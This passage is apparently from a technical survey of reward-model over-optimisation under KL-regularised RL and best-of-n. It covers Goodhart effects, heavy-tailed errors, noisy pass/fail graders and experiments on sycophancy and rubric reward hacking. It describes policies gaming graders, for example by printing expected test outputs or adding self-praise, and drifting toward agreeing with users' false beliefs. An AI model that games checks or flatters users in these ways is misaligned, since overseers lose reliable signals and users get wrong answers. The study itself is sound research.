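Averaging over prompts can hide this. Suppose nine prompts in ten behave like the example with the 0.9 offset and one in ten behaves like the example with the 1.5 offset. As the penalty weakens, the average true reward rises from 0.29 before training to a peak of about 0.94 near $\beta=0.18$, then settles at 0.90. The final average is only slightly below the peak and far above the starting value, but the policy now gives a useless answer every time on one prompt in ten.

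When the best answers are equally good, any offset determines which one the policy favours as the penalty weakens. If a warm letter in prose and an equally warm letter with bullets both deserve 1 point, a weak enough penalty makes every letter bulleted, however small $b$ is. The true reward on that prompt does not fall. But near-ties are common in training, so a small scoring error can become a habit that users notice everywhere, and users who would like some variety don't get it.

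### The change in any trait

A biased reward model can also change traits that it gives no credit for. Shapira and colleagues derive formulas that cover these too. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it does not, and let $p$ be the trait rate under the reference policy. In the notation used here, their Theorem 1 is

$$\text{trait rate under }\pi_\beta\;-\;p=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z_\beta}$$

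Here "ref" means that the covariance is calculated over the reference policy's responses. The covariance is positive if responses with the trait tend to have a larger $e^{r/\beta}$. The new trait rate is the reference average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by $Z_\beta$, and $Z_\beta$ is the reference average of $e^{r/\beta}$, so subtracting $p$ leaves the covariance divided by $Z_\beta$. If answers with lists also tend to begin with a cheerful greeting, a policy trained on a reward model that overrates lists will also produce more greetings.

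For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the formula becomes

$$\text{trait rate under }\pi_\beta\;-\;p=p(1-p)\,\frac{m_1-m_0}{Z_\beta}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over reference responses with the trait and $m_0$ the average over those without it.

When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$ and $Z_\beta$ is close to 1. The change in the trait rate is then approximately

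$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g,r)}{\beta}=\frac{p(1-p)\times\text{reward tilt}}{\beta}$$

Theorem 2 guarantees that the trait rate rises when $\beta$ is large enough, provided the covariance between trait and score is positive on average over prompts. In the list example, $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 and the tilt is 0.5, so the approximation predicts a rise of 8 percentage points at $\beta=1$, close to the exact rise of 9. At $\beta=0.05$ it predicts a rise of 160 points, which is impossible, so the approximation can't be used there.

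The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when half of the reference policy's responses have the trait, and it is zero when all or none of them do. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy will hardly increase in a policy that is confident of its own knowledge whatever the user believes, because such a policy already almost never agrees with a falsehood. This is right when the penalty is strong, but when it is weak, $(m_1-m_0)/Z_\beta$ can grow to nearly $1/p$, which cancels the small factor. In the three-response example, the favoured response came to dominate the policy from a starting probability of 0.01.

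### Why the direction can flip

The reward tilt depends on average scores, but as $\beta$ falls, $m_1$ and $m_0$ depend increasingly on the few highest scores. So a trait can become more common under a strong penalty but less common under a weak one. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which agreeing responses always score 1, while correcting responses usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher.

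Suppose that agreeing with the user always scores 1, that one correction in a hundred scores 3 and the rest score 0, and that the reference policy agrees half the time. Corrections score 0.03 on average, so agreement has an average advantage of 0.97. The best policy agrees 70 per cent of the time at $\beta=1$ and 60 per cent at $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=0.25$ it agrees only 3 per cent of the time, because it now mostly produces the rare corrections that score 3.

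That flip is a welcome one, but the opposite can happen just as easily. Swap the scores, so that corrections always score 1 and one agreeing response in a hundred scores 3. The tilt now favours correction, and at $\beta=1$ agreement drops to 30 per cent. At $\beta=0.25$ it reaches 97 per cent. A developer who measured the tilt, found it negative and concluded that the reward model discouraged sycophancy would be right about a cautious training run and badly wrong about an aggressive one. The mixed-pair statistic from the previous section has the same limitation, since it predicts the tilt. (Shapira and colleagues also tested the sign of the tilt on real reward models, where it did predict the direction of change.)

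A proof in the paper's appendix shows that when $\beta$ falls slightly, the average of a quantity rises if the quantity has a positive covariance with the reward model's score across the *current* policy's responses. This applies to the true reward, which therefore stops rising when its covariance with the score falls to zero. In the three-response example, this happens at the peak near $\beta=0.3$. A reward model can have a strong positive correlation with the true reward on the reference policy's responses and lose it entirely by that point.

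### The best-of-n version

Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so $n$ plays the part that $1/\beta$ plays in training. Theorem 3 gives the change in a trait rate as

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\;U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

where $U(y)$ is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. A response wins if the other $n-1$ draws all score lower, which has a probability of $U^{n-1}$. The formula assumes that no two draws tie for the highest score.

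Here the weight $U^{n-1}$ replaces $e^{r/\beta}$ and depends only on a response's rank, so the size of the offset matters only if it changes the ranking. With three possible responses, ties are frequent and Theorem 3 does not apply directly, but we can count the outcomes by hand. The procedure returns the poor response only if all $n$ draws are poor, and it returns the favoured response if any draw is the favoured one. The true reward is therefore $0.99^n-0.70^n$. It rises to 0.72 at $n=4$, peaks at 0.88 at $n=10$, and falls to 0.37 at $n=100$ and practically zero at $n=1000$. An offset of 1.01 would give the same figures as an offset of 1.5. With an offset of 0.9, the good response wins whenever it is drawn, and the true reward approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

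Best-of-n also has a limit, because it can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as it was. At $n=10$, a response that had a 1 per cent probability cannot rise above 10 per cent. The KL-penalised policy has no comparable limit as $\beta$ falls.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning give identical policies only if $e^{r/\beta}$ is proportional to $U^{n-1}$, so the score must rise linearly with the logarithm of a response's rank $U$. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) works out a case where this holds, with scores that follow a shifted exponential distribution. With other distributions, a given offset can affect the two methods by different amounts, so numerical results from best-of-n don't carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

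### Collapse onto one kind of output

The exponential also explains why policies lose variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the policy that maximises the objective usually has this loss of variety, known as mode collapse. The ratio between two responses' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their scores. At $\beta=0.001$, one of the settings they discuss, a score difference of a hundredth of a point makes one response about 22,000 times more likely than another that started out equally likely. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that difference means that people prefer the first response 50.25 per cent of the time.

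Suppose the reference policy divides its responses equally among ten equally good styles of answer, and the reward model overrates one style by 0.05 points. At $\beta=0.01$, that style makes up 94 per cent of the policy's responses. This is not over-optimisation in the strict sense, because the true reward of each answer is unchanged, but an error too small for most tests of a reward model to detect has almost eliminated the other nine styles.

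Exactly equal scores do not restore the variety. If two responses have the same score, the formula keeps them in their original ratio at every value of $\beta$. A good response that was 29 times rarer than another good response stays 29 times rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues observe that common settings, with a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, therefore tend to concentrate the best policy on a single high-scoring region, whichever training algorithm developers use. An offset can determine which region that is. (Their remedy is to raise the reward of good responses that the reference policy seldom gives.)

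### How closely real training follows the formula

All of these figures are for a perfectly optimised policy that can give any probability to any response. Real training only approximates this.

The policy has to produce a response before the reward model can score it. Under the formula, a one-in-a-million response can dominate at a small enough $\beta$, but a training run may never sample it. Once the policy has sampled an overrated response, related responses can become more likely too, so the policy may shift quickly towards something as easy to find as a bulleted list.

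Stopping training early can limit how far the policy moves, much as a KL penalty does. At every step, an idealised algorithm with no KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, for some small $\eta$, and then rescales the probabilities. After $t$ steps it has multiplied each reference probability by $e^{\eta t r}$, up to rescaling, which gives exactly the best policy for $\beta=1/(\eta t)$. Running it for twice as long is therefore like halving $\beta$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result under idealised learning, where the logarithm of the probability ratio between two outcomes changes linearly and collapse follows from the aim of maximising expected reward. Real language models share parameters between responses, so their probabilities don't change this regularly.

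Those shared parameters can reduce variety more than the formula predicts. In Dymetman's toy example, a model writes three-symbol sequences from a three-symbol alphabet and receives a reward of 1 if the first and last symbols match, as they do in nine sequences. As $\beta$ falls, the ideal policy keeps all nine in their original proportions. Dymetman's policy could not represent that ideal because it conditioned each symbol only on the one before it. At $\beta=0.2$ it put 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97 per cent on just one of them. A policy that could represent the ideal also collapsed at small $\beta$, because of the path gradient ascent took. Language models are far more flexible than this toy, but Dymetman argues that it is also much easier for them to memorise a few high-scoring outputs than to preserve a whole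 distribution. If so, the formula understates how much variety they lose under a weak penalty.

Finally, the $\beta$ in a training recipe may not have the effect that the formula gives it. Developers have to estimate the KL divergence from samples, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four common ways to do this. Only one of them pushes the policy, on average, in the direction that the stated objective requires, and it is not the one that GRPO made popular. With a third, the penalty's average push is zero at any $\beta$, so it adds noise to training without holding the policy back. When Shah and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, training became unstable at three of the four values of $\beta$ they tried.

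## Why does a systematic bias behave differently from random error?

Random errors in a reward model make training less efficient, but the responses still improve. A systematic bias can make the responses worse. The outcome depends on how the error relates to the true reward, especially among the highest-scoring responses.

### Random error dilutes the gain

Suppose that each score is the true reward plus an error, and that the error is independent of the true reward, so the quality of a response gives no clue to its error. A response with a very high score is then probably both good and lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of each to expect. If the true reward and the error both follow bell curves, then

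$$\text{expected true gain}=\text{proxy gain}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

The proxy gain is how far a response's score lies above the average score, and the true gain is the same difference measured in true reward. If the true reward and the random error have equal variance, the true gain is on average half the proxy gain. With both variances equal to 1, best-of-10 gives an average proxy gain of 2.18 and a true gain of 1.09, while best-of-1000 gives 4.58 and 2.29. A perfect reward model would give true gains of 1.54 and 3.24. The average true reward therefore rises more slowly than the score but does not fall as the number of samples increases.

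Training with a KL penalty handles independent error even better. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and when the score is a sum, this factor splits in two:

$$e^{r/\beta}=e^{r^*/\beta}\times e^{\text{error}/\beta}$$

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly models a flawed reward as a weighted sum of a true part and a spurious part. If the error is independent of the true reward, it favours good and bad responses equally. The policy's average true reward at any given $\beta$ is then the same as it would be with a perfect reward model, as long as the average of $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$ is finite. However, the policy also moves towards responses that the reward model overrates by chance, which increases its KL divergence. If the true reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, the policy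 uses twice as much KL divergence for the same true gain.

Independent error of this kind therefore can't explain a fall in the true reward during training. Gao and colleagues drew this conclusion from their experiments, in which the true reward first rose and then fell.

Could the reason be that the error is correlated with the true reward? Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the bell-curve model to allow for this. Write $v$ for the variance of the true reward, $w$ for the variance of the error and $c$ for their covariance. Among responses with extreme scores, each extra point of score then brings

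$$\frac{v+c}{v+w+2c}$$

points of true reward. The denominator is the variance of the score, so it is positive. The fraction is negative only if $c<-v$, which is possible only when the error varies more than the true reward does, a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude by assumption. With $v=1$, $w=4$ and $c=-1.5$, each extra point of score loses a quarter of a point of true reward.

In that case, though, the true reward falls from the start. When the distributions are bell curves, optimisation either always helps or always hurts. The true reward can rise and then fall only if its relationship to the score changes during optimisation.

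### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example with lists |
|---|---|---|
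| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error | The top-scoring answer is partly lucky, whatever its format |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches cases where the old relationship fails | Lists helped in recipes, but the policy now puts them in condolence letters |
| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the goal | Careful answers often had lists, but adding bullets does not make an answer careful |
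| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the measure | A policy works out what the grader rewards and supplies it |

The formula for independent error describes the regressional kind of Goodhart effect, while a fixed offset belongs mainly to the extremal and causal kinds. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of an extremal effect, the goal differs from the measure by one constant below some threshold and by another constant above it. The condolence letter example in the previous section fits this model exactly, because the score equals the true reward up to 1 and only the overrated list scores higher.

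The offset is causal because the policy can add bullets without changing the substance of an answer. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher altering grades to raise them.

The same bias can be extremal or causal, depending on where it came from. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length, the effect is extremal. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, padding an answer produces a causal effect. They attribute the fall in their experiments mainly to extremal effects. They did not expect adversarial effects, because they considered their models too weak for them.

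### Rare but enormous errors

Independent error can also cause trouble if it is occasionally huge. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty gives very little protection when scores are heavy-tailed.

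Their Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite average, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. The proof constructs this second distribution by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a score above $x$ is $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1. Scores above a million then have a probability of $10^{-18}$. Raising this to one in ten thousand adds about 150 points to the average score, but the KL divergence is only 0.003 nats. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could add at most 0.08 points. Theorem 2 shows that whenever scores are light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the gain, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

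Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, whose scores depend only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the reward model's scores heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence. By Theorem 2, these policies also have almost no gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The error need not be independent of the true reward. However, the theorems show only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues did not train any policy to test whether training would produce one.

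Theorem 4 shows that the best policy's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided that the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, the true reward has no upper limit, and scores vary continuously. Theorems 5 and 6 reach similar conclusions for a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only responses that score above a rising threshold. When the error is independent of the true reward, the true reward falls back to its original average if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, and grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough.

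*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error distribution is critical. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Catastrophic Goodhart is the weak kind by this definition, despite its name, because the true reward ends up about where it was before training.

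### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

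Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used this sequence 1 per cent of the time would gain about 0.02 points but diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats, a far worse trade-off than in the heavy-tailed example above. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so worse cases may exist. The tests also measured scores rather than errors, although light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors.

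Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also note, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. To test the effect of heavy tails, they had to create them by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these scores, using a stronger reward model's score as a stand-in for the true reward. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. It was much steadier when they replaced the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which gives a larger penalty for making a response many times likelier than before. Raising the scores to a power in this way does not change their order, so the collapse came from the size of the extreme scores. The experiment supports the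 claim that heavy tails are dangerous, but it is not evidence that ordinary reward models have them.

If real reward models are light-tailed, independent error cannot explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, because light-tailed independent error is harmless. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent. A policy that seeks out high-error responses may be seeking out features that people dislike. They also leave open the possibility that a better search would find heavy tails in public reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavy tails that the public ones lack.

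### Why the reassuring theorem does not cover an offset

An offset takes only two values, 0 and $b$, so it is as light-tailed as an error can be. It multiplies the odds of the favoured behaviour by $e^{b/\beta}$, but it can never add more than $b$ to a policy's average score. Because no response is scored below its true reward or more than $b$ above it, the policy that is best by the biased scores comes within $b$ of the best possible value of the true objective, with the KL penalty included.

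Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove more general guarantees for policies that learn their rewards by trial and error. When the error has a known maximum size, that size appears as an explicit term in the guarantee. They do not test this result on language models.

A limit of $b$ is reassuring only when $b$ is small compared with the differences in true reward. In the condolence example, the offset was larger than the whole range of true reward, so the limit did not rule out even the largest possible loss.

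Theorem 4 establishes more than a limit, but it requires the error to be independent of the true reward. An offset meets this requirement if responses with the favoured behaviour have the same distribution of true reward as other responses. If bulleted and plain answers are equally good, bulleted answers can come to dominate without lowering the true reward, as in the first table of the previous section. If bullets make some answers worse, the offset is no longer independent of the true reward, and the theorem does not apply.

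The dependence can be almost invisible before training. In the condolence example, the correlation between the error and the true reward is only −0.06 under the reference policy. Seven responses in ten are curt notes with zero true reward and zero error, and they hide the negative relationship between error and true reward across the other two kinds of response. By $\beta=0.15$ the curt notes have almost disappeared, and the correlation is almost −1.

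An error can also be zero on average at every level of quality and still break the theorem. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one point of the average get a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get none. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling answers, so the true reward levels off when it should grow without limit. (The paper gives its final value as 0, but it works out at 1, because the better answers among the middling ones are likelier to reach a high threshold.)

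Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true reward is smallest. As the score rises, the true reward falls to its minimum, and it falls *faster* when the error's tail is lighter. Developers therefore need to know which responses get the errors, as well as whether the reward model has light tails.

### Right-or-wrong verdicts

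Many graders give only a verdict, such as whether a program passes its tests. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training with such a grader when some of its verdicts are wrong. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers that pass, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that pass. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, then correct answers lead wrong ones by an average of

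$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

A perfect grader has $J=1$, a coin toss has $J=0$, and a grader that passes wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative $J$. For GRPO without a KL penalty, Rad and colleagues derive the speed at which the share $p$ of wrong answers changes. In the simplest case it is

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. Apart from $J$ and the minus sign, every factor is positive while the policy gives both right and wrong answers. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and a smaller $J$ only makes this slower. If $J$ is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over.

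Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the test suite's verdicts to produce each $J$ and averaged five runs per setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| $J$ | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
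| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The reversal at $J = 0$ is clear, and even a grader that marked 70 per cent of correct answers wrong still helped. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ may be partly due to answers that ran over the length limit, which automatically earned zero. The experiment did not establish that all graders with a positive $J$ lead to the same final accuracy, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the scores still differed.

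A KL penalty should make the reversal less abrupt. In the theory, it pulls the share of wrong answers back towards its starting value, so the share settles at an intermediate point where the penalty balances the reward. Without GRPO's rescaling, the formula for the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a wrong answer by $e^{-J/\beta}$. Starting from 87 per cent wrong answers, with $\beta=0.1$, the share settles at 95 per cent for $J=-0.1$, stays at 87 per cent for $J=0$ and falls to 25 per cent for $J=0.3$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the share again tends to 0 or 100 per cent, unless $J=0$. Rad and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero in their experiments, so they did not test this part of the theory.

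They also flipped verdicts at random, which is the benign case. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and the grader passes 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, so $J=0.7$. The false passes might fall on wrong answers at random. Or they might all go to one kind of wrong answer, such as programs that simply print the outputs the tests expect. If a fifth of wrong answers are of this kind and always pass, and the rest never do, the grader has exactly the same error rates. The best policy is very different:

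| $\beta$ | Correct answers, random false passes | Correct answers, false passes all of one kind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 40% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 3% |

In the right-hand column, $J$ changes as the policy changes. Wrong answers that fail the tests disappear first, so a growing share of the remaining wrong answers pass. The false-positive rate therefore climbs from 20 per cent towards 100 per cent, and $J$ falls from 0.7 towards −0.1. The share of correct answers peaks at 76 per cent, near $\beta=0.28$, at the point where $J$ crosses zero. Rad and colleagues' equation covers this case in principle, because it gives the direction of learning at each moment and its error rates may drift, but they tested only fixed rates.

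A developer who measures $J$ only once, on the starting policy's answers, can therefore get a good result from a grader that will later mislead the policy. The language-model judges that accepted a single colon as an answer are an extreme case, because that mistake adds almost nothing to the false-positive rate until a policy starts answering with colons.

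## What do experiments with a known true reward show?

When people are the judges, the true reward is hard to measure, so a rising score could mean that the answers are improving or that the model is exploiting a bias. Researchers avoid this problem by fixing the true reward in advance. Some use a large reward model in place of human judges, while others use questions with known answers or add a bonus of known size to a judge's scores.

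### A reward model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the founding experiment. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. Human labels would have cost too much, because small differences in quality take many comparisons to measure. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, once with PPO and once with best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

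One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the top answer by proxy score was a rambling one about a tornado. Its proxy score was far higher than the sponge's (0.90 against 0.23), but its gold score was −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the top answer was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. Results for single prompts are this erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

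### The two curves

Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. The gold scores then fit these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-k\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a'-k'\ln d)$$

The paper calls the coefficients α and β, but its β is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. Roughly, $a$ is how fast the true reward rises at first, and $k$ is how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it.

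The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $a-2kd$, is zero:

$$d^{*}=\frac{a}{2k},\qquad R(d^{*})=\frac{a^{2}}{4k}$$

A caption in the paper gives $a/2k$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

Suppose that $a=1$ and $k=0.2$. The gain then peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, or 6.25 nats. The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain would fall back to zero at 25 nats, but getting there would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, which is far more than is practical.

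Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way. Its curve peaks at $d=e^{a'/k'-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A training run can reach that point by continuing. The formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold for very small divergences.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* chose its best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. The formula then fitted the results of a new experiment with 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve also extrapolated well from small divergences to large ones, but its formula was chosen after the results at large divergences were known. The paper found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's scores, which grow roughly in proportion to $d$. The curves can therefore predict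 the policy's true reward, but not exactly how much the proxy will overrate it.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same improvement or the same amount of over-optimisation. Ten nats is therefore a lot for best-of-n but not much for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and peaked at a higher gold score.

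### What moved the peak

Larger reward models did better. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $a'$ fitted every size, and only $k'$ fell as the proxies grew. The location of the peak depends exponentially on $a'/k'$, so reducing $k'$ by a fifth, from $0.5a'$ to $0.4a'$, moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.

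More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference to it.

Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They had thought the larger policy might exploit the proxy sooner. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

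None of these runs used a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The policy followed the same curve and settled at an earlier point, so the penalty worked like early stopping, as it does for an idealised policy. However, the penalised policies had higher *proxy* scores at a given divergence, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

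The reinforcement-learning curve also implies that retraining the reward model during optimisation helps. Suppose a distance $d$ is split into $m$ equal stages, each with a fresh reward model. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is $k'd\ln m$ higher than with a single reward model. This result is calculated from the fitted curve and was not tested. It cannot hold for very large $m$ because the formula fails at short distances.

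### What a gold model leaves out

The gold model made every label without error or inconsistency, so the proxies were not trained on biased labels. They made errors because they were small, had limited data, or had to score answers unlike those they had trained on. The experiment therefore shows that over-optimisation can happen without biased labels, but it gives little evidence of how much worse biased labels would make it.

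A gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgement, and it can share the proxy's biases. If both models overrate long answers, padding raises both scores and the experiment counts this as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a further source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Choosing a gold judge from a different model family should make shared errors less common. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this, but still cautions that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

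The main limitation for studying bias is that a fall in the gold score doesn't show which of the proxy's errors the policy is exploiting. The proxy may over-reward length, confident nonsense or some feature nobody has identified. An experiment has to isolate a particular bias to test its effect.

### Experiments with one known bias

Sycophancy on factual questions is a good candidate, because the user's suggested answer can be identified as wrong without a gold model. Shapira and colleagues found that their reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was about the same in all three models, which ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the language model's previous answer with "Are you sure?" Developers often use much larger reward models, for which the exact share may differ.

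They then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They sorted the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average score. They had measured the tilt on one language model's answers, and they ran best-of-$n$ on answers from another. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had.

The prediction could have failed, because at large $n$ a few top-scoring answers can outweigh the tilt. One reward model pushed behaviour in opposite directions on different prompts, and these effects would have partly cancelled in the overall rate. A public model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from. However, both models were off the shelf, so this comparison provides less evidence about the measured tilts.

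In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of such a tilt for a set of trivia questions. They allowed a Qwen model only two answers to each question, the correct one and the wrong one the user believed, and instructed a judge to reward agreement with the user. With only two answers, they could apply the exponential formula for the best policy exactly, using the model's real starting probabilities and the judge's real scores. The model was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time at the start, and the best policy at $\beta=0.25$ was wrong 37.7 per cent of the time.

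Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to testing a pure offset in a real training run. One judge scored each response against a written rubric, and a second judge checked only whether the response had a chosen trait. The policy's reward was the first judge's score, plus 0.5 if the trait was present. This bonus was large, since they counted a score above 0.5 from the first judge as success. The four traits were certain words, a fixed output format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. For each trait, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

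The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The reward it trained on kept rising while the first judge's score levelled off or fell. The table gives the step at which exploitation began and the trained policy's score on a separate benchmark for the same kind of task. An odds ratio above 1 means that, in the first 60 steps, successful responses were more likely than unsuccessful ones to have the trait, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely.

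| Dataset and trait | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** (untrained 31.7, no bonus 33.3) | | | |
| Certain words | 1.09 | step 116 | 27.3 |
| Fixed format | 0.86 | step 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 | 23.7 |
| Blessings | – | not exploited | – |
| **Health** (untrained 42.8, no bonus 47.4) | | | |
| Blessings | 1.02 | step 68 | 43.2 |
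| Certain words | 0.91 | step 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 | 36.1 |
| Fixed format | – | not exploited | – |

Although the bonus was always the same size, exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, or not at all. The policy found a trait sooner if the trait already tended to accompany good responses, because ordinary training makes such a trait more common and gives the policy more chances to find the bonus. There were only six runs, but this pattern held in both datasets. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the trait was too rare for the policy to find in time, an obstacle that the formula for the best policy leaves out.

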